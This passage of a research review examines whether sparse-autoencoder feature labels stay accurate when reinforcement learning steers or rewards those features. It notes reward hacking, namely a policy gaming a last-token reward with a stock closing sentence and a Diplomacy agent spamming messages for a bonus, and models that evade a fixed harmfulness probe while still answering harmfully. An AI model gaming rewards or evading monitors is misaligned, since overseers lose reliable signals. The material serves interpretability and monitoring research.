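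The policy also can't be just a fixed mask, because the best single vector tested, added at every token, reduced the smaller model's loss only to 5.39.

The broad finding about style is still plausible, because removing the changes to those features had a large effect and the damage to the text was visibly in its formatting. The list of amplified features is a much less reliable account of what the policy learned. For the larger model, it includes French computer instructions and medical statistics.

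### One feature at each token

In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) used a policy that amplifies one feature at a time, which makes its choices easier to trace. Before each new token, a two-layer network scores every SAE feature from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The policy samples a feature according to these scores during training and picks the highest-scoring feature during testing. It then multiplies that feature's direction by a fixed strength c and adds the result to the activations.

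A mask limits the policy's choice to a small starting set of features and any others that have already been active while the model wrote the answer. The reward depends on the task. For example, it is 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, or 1 for refusing a harmful request. A second network, the *critic*, predicts the reward from the activations, and training favours choices that do better than predicted.

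The gains were mostly small. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.6% to 55.7%. On MMLU it rose by 3.3 points, but almost all of that came from giving answers in a valid format. In a direct comparison, simply restricting the model to the letters A to D gave 55.2%, and the trained policy 55.6%. Two other tasks show how much the choice of feature mattered:

| Feature amplified | Unbiased answers to ambiguous questions | Harmful requests refused |
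|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 41.5% |
| Random | 58.4% | 45.4% |
| The most active | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| Chosen by the policy | 65.9% | 49.1% |

Only the trained policy clearly helped on the ambiguous questions. On harmful requests, amplifying whichever feature was most active gave most of the gain, so the policy's choice of features added little that their labels could explain.

Cho and colleagues also list ten features that tended to help on GSM8K and ten that tended to hurt. Half of the pairs of figures below are for features that helped, and half are for features that hurt. The figures are counts of answers that steering changed.

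| Label | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and schematic representations | 15 | 4 |
| The word "vice" and related terms | 11 | 4 |
| Mathematical operations and expressions | 19 | 9 |
| Mathematical expressions or equations | 1 | 10 |
| Understanding and problem-solving processes | 10 | 17 |
| Mathematical notation and geometric properties | 7 | 16 |

Mathematics appears in two of the ten helpful labels and four of the ten harmful ones, and someone choosing features by label would probably have picked those harmful four. In one worked example, the model had to calculate how far a walker goes in 2 hours at 3 miles an hour. Amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" led it to the correct calculation, while a feature about "claims and benefits" in another layer led it to divide instead of multiply. The researchers conclude that labels have "limited predictive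 value" for steering.

That seems right, but the counts don't establish that the word "vice" helps with arithmetic. If a feature made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about one time in eight, and the researchers picked these features out of many. The policy also amplifies a feature at every token of a long solution, so one feature can be credited with a correction that another caused.

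Because of the mask, the policy mostly chooses among features that are already active, so an accurate label gives some information about the text in which the policy made its choice. It doesn't explain why amplifying the feature should earn a reward.

### Descriptions of inputs and of effects

An *input-side description* of a feature covers the texts that activate it, and an *output-side description* covers what the model tends to write when the feature's value rises. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two ways to write output-side descriptions that take little compute. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that produces next-token scores and lists the tokens with the highest results. The other sets the feature to a high value on random texts and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. In both cases, a language model turns the list into a description.

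They tested each description against the feature's inputs and its effect on the model's outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and, separately, with each of two random features. A judge model then read the description and picked which of the three resulting sets of texts matched it.

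For Gemma-2 SAE features on the main activation vector, descriptions written from activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, while output-side descriptions passed 55% to 57% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. If the judge guessed when a description didn't help, it could identify the effect from the activation-based descriptions for only about a quarter of the features, and from the output-side descriptions for about a third. The output-side descriptions did worse than the activation-based ones on the input test. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests.

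For most of the features that Liu and colleagues could describe in both ways, the two descriptions differed in meaning. The size of the difference depends partly on the layer. Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of Gemma-2 models mainly reflect the tokens that activate them and have almost no direct effect on the output tokens tied to their direction. In the last third of the layers, the pattern reverses.

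The FSRL adapter acts on layer 12, which is in the first half of both models. The features there may still matter a great deal, but their effect has to pass through many later layers. For example, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes features that, when amplified, activate later features that direct the model's attention to the answer. A list of the tokens a feature promotes could easily miss this role.

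A feature can be an excellent indicator of a concept but a poor way to control the model, as the Countdown probe was before training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports better agreement between the two in a driving model. The study edited road scenes by adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, or by turning a green light red, and found which features responded. Amplifying those features tended to change braking in the expected direction. However, the researchers looked only at the most responsive features, and braking is a single quantity with an obvious link to a stop sign, whereas honesty has no such simple link to a language model's next word.

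### Values that no text has produced

A label written from activating texts covers only the range of activation values in those texts. Steering can push a feature beyond that range, set it to an ordinary value in a context where it would normally be off, or turn on features that never occur together. The texts used to write the label contain no examples of these cases.

Very high values have a predictable problem. Each later block usually rescales the activations to a standard length before using them. Suppose the policy adds a direction at right angles to h, with c times the length of h. After rescaling, the original activations make up a fraction

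1 / √(1 + c²)

of the vector's length. That is 0.71 when c is 1 and 0.10 when c is 10. As c grows, the later layers receive less and less information about the text and more and more of the one direction. Arad and colleagues give an example with a feature that promotes "hair". At a suitable strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, and at a high strength it only repeated the word.

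The right steering strength differs between features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) partly predicted how much steering a feature needs from how close its direction is to those of other features. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in absolute value, so most of the variation remains unexplained. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, MMLU accuracy peaked at a strength of 50 and returned to near its unsteered level at 100. When they kept the GSM8K policy but let the strength vary from token to token, accuracy fell from 55.7% to between 40% and 42%, well below that of the unsteered model. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a feature label that omits strength.

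Output-side descriptions have a similar weakness, because researchers often write or test them with the feature activated strongly. To compute the output score, Arad and colleagues raise a feature by ten times the value of the most active feature on the prompt. An effect found at that strength may not appear at the lower values a policy uses.

Ferrao and colleagues suspect that their adapter drove style features to extreme values because it was trained without a KL penalty or anything similar. This would explain the garbled text, but they didn't compare these values with the features' values on ordinary text. In the printed examples, the adapter's average change to the five features it used most was between 0.22 and 0.51, which could be large or small depending on each feature's normal range. The penalty on the size of v also discourages extreme values.

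### Labelled features as the reward

Input-side labels are better suited to a reward model, which only has to read text. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one called SARM from Llama 3 models. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer, removed the layers above it, and computed the reward from the features active at an answer's last token:

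r = Σ w_i · z_i

Here z_i is a feature's value and w_i is its weight. Training fitted the weights to pairs of preferred and rejected answers and adjusted the layers below the SAE at the same time. This changes the SAE's input activations, but the labels were written afterwards, so they at least describe the finished model.

In SARM, raising z_i by one unit adds exactly w_i to the reward, so measuring a feature's effect on the reward doesn't require a steering experiment. It is still uncertain which texts activate the feature. GPT-4o wrote each feature's label from texts that activate it in RM-Bench, a collection of answers for testing reward models. The published prompt also includes an instruction to score consistency from 1 to 5, but the score is based on the same texts, so it doesn't show whether the label predicts which new texts will activate the feature.

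In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested a feature on new texts. They picked the feature most associated with safe answers in RM-Bench and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, the rewards of preferred answers to safety questions rose, while other rewards hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature is active mainly on safe answers, among answers that were not optimized for SARM's reward.

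SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3. That benchmark also consists of existing answers. The researchers didn't train a policy on SARM's reward, so they didn't check any label on outputs optimised against it.

In SARM, a feature labelled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and one of the three example texts printed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Since SARM reads only the last token, a policy could try to raise its reward by ending every answer with that sentence, whether or not the answer is ethical.

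*IR³* (2026) uses a similar sum to look for this kind of problem after training. It reconstructs the reward a policy seems to be following, splits it into SAE features, and looks for those that give high scores to bad behaviour. An auditor would still need labels for those features that are accurate on the trained policy's own texts.

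## Testing a label before and after training

No published study seems to have trained a policy to activate an SAE feature and then rescored the feature's label. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses SAE features to decide which tokens in a solution deserve credit. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. A token earns extra credit if its features resemble those of tokens in the right solutions more than those of tokens in the wrong ones. The features shape the training, but the method doesn't reward any particular feature.

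Zhao and colleagues ran the original model and the trained versions on the same maths solutions and programs. Of the 1,000 features active most often before training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. They conclude that the most common concepts stayed largely the same. But the overlap depends only on how often each feature is active, so a feature active on 3% of tokens before training and on an entirely different 3% afterwards could count as unchanged. The comparison also used no labels, and it left out text shift because the texts were the same for every model.

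### The four cells

A fuller test would have the old and the trained policy answer the same prompts, and have both models read all the answers. This gives four combinations of text and reading model. In each one, researchers collect texts that activate the feature and measure the precision of the label written before training. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Read by the old model | Read by the trained model |
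|---|---|---|
| Texts from the old policy | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Texts from the trained policy | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Label precision falls by 0.52 in total. Changing the texts while keeping the old model lowers it by 0.50, and then switching to the trained model lowers it by another 0.02. In the opposite order, switching models lowers it by 0.05 and changing the texts lowers it by another 0.47. The change of texts therefore accounts for 90% to 96% of the loss, depending on the order.

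The model that reads a text affects whether the feature activates on it, but not whether the label fits it. The threshold for "active" must therefore be the same in all four cells, and so must the prompt format. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a refusal feature that was found on chat-formatted text and failed to generalise to web text, and *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* reports that a chat template shifted the readings of the rewarded features.

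Someone who reads a feature only from a frozen copy needs only the left column. The right column matters for monitoring the trained policy through its own activations. When Prasad and colleagues moved their reward probes to the trained policy, they compared the two cells in the bottom row, but they ranked repairs instead of measuring precision.

Precision can also fall when the feature responds to each kind of text exactly as before. Let q be the share of texts that have the property, t the share of those texts that activate the feature, and f the share of the other texts that activate it. Then:

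label precision = t·q / (t·q + f·(1 − q))

Suppose the feature activates on 60% of texts with the property (t = 0.60) and 5% of texts without it (f = 0.05). Precision is 0.92 if half the texts have the property, but 0.57 if only a tenth do. Precision can therefore fall because the policy has become worse at the task and fewer texts have the property, even if t and f stay the same. If the policy has found a new way to activate the feature without the property, f will rise. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to judge some texts that don't activate the feature. Once nearly every text activates it, as at the end of the Countdown runs, precision is about q, the share of texts with the property.

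Changing the text can also lower t without any training. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested Gemma-3-27B features that had Neuronpedia labels describing content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At the deepest of four layers, these features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases but on 30.1% of Serbian versions. Serbian can be converted exactly between its two alphabets, yet the features were inactive on 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. Karne points out that selecting the features on English and Russian sentences favours those two languages, but this can't explain the difference between the alphabets.

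### How many texts and features

With n activating texts in a cell, the standard error of a precision p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 0.05 for 100 texts. A sample of 100 per cell is enough to establish the main result in the table, since a drop from 0.90 to 0.40 is nearly nine standard errors of the difference. A drop from 0.90 to 0.85 is only about one. To detect the smaller drop four times out of five, researchers would need about 680 texts per cell, assuming separate samples. Running both models on the same texts reduces this number, because texts that activate the feature in both models contribute equally to both precisions, so much of the sampling error cancels.

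The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, which sixteen solutions to the same puzzle are not. It is therefore better to take one text per prompt, or to calculate the error from differences between prompts. A conclusion about labels in general also needs many features, because even 10,000 texts for one feature are evidence about only one label. Karne allowed for this by resampling whole features when calculating intervals, which made the intervals wider. Van der Ben and colleagues found unstable scores, which is a further reason to draw several samples for each cell.

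The test should also cover several points in training. In the runs Du and colleagues studied, about 86% of the total rise in the amplified features came in the first 50 steps. Testing only at the start and end of a long run would not show whether a label failed at once or only under heavy optimisation.

### Controls

Even a large drop doesn't prove that rewarding the feature caused it. Researchers should also score comparison features from the same layer that they didn't reward. Before training, these features should have a similar activation frequency, precision and kind of label to the rewarded one. If the rewarded feature's label loses 0.52 and the comparison features' labels lose 0.10 on average, about 0.42 of the loss is specific to the rewarded feature. Some comparison features should point in quite different directions from the rewarded one, because the reward may also raise the activations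 of features that point in similar directions.

Another control is a second policy that starts from the same model and trains for as long on a different reward, such as an exact verifier. Ideally, both policies end up about equally far from the starting model in KL divergence, since a policy that has moved further will usually write more unfamiliar text. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data released with an anonymous paper, includes a more extreme version of this control, a reinforcement learning run with shuffled rewards. Such a run still changes the weights, but its rewards carry no information about which answers are good.

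The samples should cover the whole range of activation strengths, because training may push most activations to the top of the old range or beyond it. If precision at each strength is the same as before, overall precision has changed only because some strengths have become more common. If precision has fallen among texts with the same activation strength, the trained policy is writing texts that don't fit the label and that the old policy seldom wrote. Texts with activations above the old maximum need their own group, because there are no old texts at those strengths to compare them with.

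Whoever judges whether a label fits a text shouldn't know which policy wrote it or whether the feature was active on it. The judge may still recognise the trained policy's style, such as the numbered steps in the Countdown solutions, so an exact check is better wherever one exists. The judge also shouldn't be the language model that supplied the training grades, as Gemini was in the hallucination study.

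In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) show how to measure a property separately from the training signal. They taught Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence, then tried several ways of suppressing them. In one, they computed a score for the trait from a model's activations and subtracted it from the reward. A judge then counted how many sampled answers still showed the trait. Comparing such verdicts with the feature's readings on the same answers would give the label's precision and recall.

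To test for a change in causal effect, researchers give the original and trained models the same opening text, add the same direction at the same strength, and measure an effect that the label predicts. Du and colleagues did this for the original model. When they steered with a feature they had interpreted as arithmetic operators, the model wrote more operators and fewer content words. The trained model may already write more operators without steering, so researchers should compare the changes that steering produces in each model. They also need many random directions, rather than one per test, and a few unrewarded features as controls.

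A probe's test result may depend on how researchers fitted the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail tests of this kind. Ridge regression, which includes such a penalty, gave directions close to those found by intervening on the network.

### What a fresh label adds

If precision has fallen, the old label describes a smaller share of the texts that activate the feature, but the score doesn't show what the feature responds to now. To find out, researchers can write a new label from the trained policy's texts. Suppose the old label is "the answer is correct" and the new one is "numbered steps leading to a firm conclusion", with a precision of 0.95 on those texts. The new label's precision doesn't make the old label any more accurate, and anyone who rewarded the feature to get correct answers still has a policy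 that writes numbered steps.

The new label is most useful when researchers also score it on the old policy's texts. If it fits 93% of the old activating texts, the feature probably responded to numbered steps all along, and the old label worked only because solutions with numbered steps were usually right. If it fits only 20% of the old texts that activate the feature in the old model, the trained policy is activating the feature with a kind of text that rarely did so before.

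*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares fresh and old labels without training a policy. It measures F1 on three datasets, first with labels rewritten for each dataset and then with old labels from one large collection of chats. With the old labels, the features of an SAE for a 70-billion-parameter model had a similar spread of F1 scores on all three datasets. This is encouraging, although individual labels could still have scored differently from one dataset to another.

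Training a fresh SAE on the new policy makes the comparison harder, because a feature may have no match in the new SAE due to a different random starting point rather than the new policy. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) separates features that reappear when researchers repeat the SAE training from those that tend not to. The unstable features more often have labels about fragments of words, and a language model given only the labels could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time.

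Starting each SAE from the previous one, as Xu and colleagues did, keeps the features matched, but retraining still moves them. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measured this by retraining the SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model, so any movement had to come from the retraining. Another option is a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained on several models at once. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used one to compare a base model with two trained versions. Reinforcement learning mostly kept the shared features and changed how strongly they were active, while supervised fine-tuning produced many more features specific to the tuned model. Neither the null-step control nor the crosscoder shows whether a shared feature's label still fits.

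### What a retrained probe adds

When an old probe stops working, a new one can show whether the concept is still readable from the activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information was still there. A rotation recovered about half of what the probes had lost, and a more general linear correction recovered the rest. The researchers also trained a model to make its activations agree with what a probe could reconstruct. New probes were then less accurate too, so this training had removed information instead of moving it.

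*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) penalised models whenever a probe detected harmfulness in their answers, and backpropagated through the probe. With a fixed probe, the model's activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model still gave harmful answers. When the probe was updated after every change to the model, harmful answers became much less common. A new probe trained on the finished model had about the same AUROC as one trained on the base model.

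That is evidence against the prediction that repeated updating makes a policy impossible to probe, at least for the models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. But the fixed probe's label no longer held, because a low reading did not mean that an answer was harmless, even if a new probe could have detected the harm.

The researchers refitted the updated probes each time on the current model's activations for the same labelled answers. This corrects for activation shift but not for text shift, because those answers don't include what the policy has since learned to write. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model gave a recipe for a chicken "bomb dish", which is harmless but unlike an ordinary refusal. Someone has to judge a sample of such answers to find out whether a probe is accurate on them, as the bottom row of the four-cell test also requires.

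### Labels for a policy in training

Even an accurate label may be of little help in understanding a policy. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. They trained Qwen3-235B to play, mainly by rewarding it for gaining territory, with no KL penalty. They then ran the games through a separate frozen model, Gemma 3 27B, and applied an SAE with about 262,000 features to its activations. The reward didn't depend on the features, and there could be no activation shift because Gemma was frozen.

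Yan and colleagues looked for features whose activity rose or fell over 25 rounds of training. A language model labelled these features from the game texts and grouped related ones. For example, it put four features about empire and royal titles into a group for speaking like Napoleon (the policy played France). For comparison, language models summarised the games and proposed their own descriptions of what had changed.

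Three developers of the training environment rated the descriptions without knowing their source. In the other two tests, language models and then volunteers saw a short excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and had to pick the later one. They did this both with and without a description to help them.

| Source of the description | Developers: clear | Developers: helpful | Significantly helped language models | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
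|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE features | 83% | 85% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single SAE features | 72% | 63% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Summaries | 86% | 90% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The developers liked the summaries best, but these were the least useful in both of the other tests. Ratings of how good a description seems are therefore a poor substitute for a test. (The counts in the middle of the table need some caution, since none of the examples printed for single features or summaries reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05.)

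The result for language models is better evidence about labels than about training. If a behaviour was supposed to increase, the late excerpt came from text that activated the feature and the early one was random. A model could usually answer correctly by picking the excerpt that fitted the description. So most of the group labels fitted their activating texts well enough to distinguish those texts from random ones. Yan and colleagues didn't score the labels separately on early and late games. Doing so, with Gemma as the reading model, would have filled the left column of the four-cell test.

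The volunteers' results are much noisier. Each of the 32 volunteers answered at most five questions with a description, so each description had about eight answers and a standard error of up to 18 points. Without help, the volunteers were right 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing. With descriptions from SAE features, accuracy averaged 57% and ranged from 100% for a feature group about dividing the map into spheres of influence to 20% for one about negotiating in foreign languages. Several of the excerpt pairs for the foreign-language group contained no such negotiation, so its label may not have fitted everything that activated its features.

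Yan and colleagues also gave ten of the descriptions to an untrained model as advice, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, but the published averages and spreads, with ten games in each group, give about 0.06. Whichever p-value is right, the experiment tests whether the descriptions name good tactics, and a description could do that even if it mislabels the feature.

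Their firmest check of a label compared SAE features with counts from a simple text-matching program. The reward included a small bonus for each message, and late in training the policy began sending the same messages repeatedly. It also began repeating entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. One SAE feature tracked the duplicate messages and another tracked the duplicate diary entries, and the program's counts rose along with both. The labels passed this check on text from a policy that was exploiting its reward, but the policy was rewarded for sending messages, not for activating the features.
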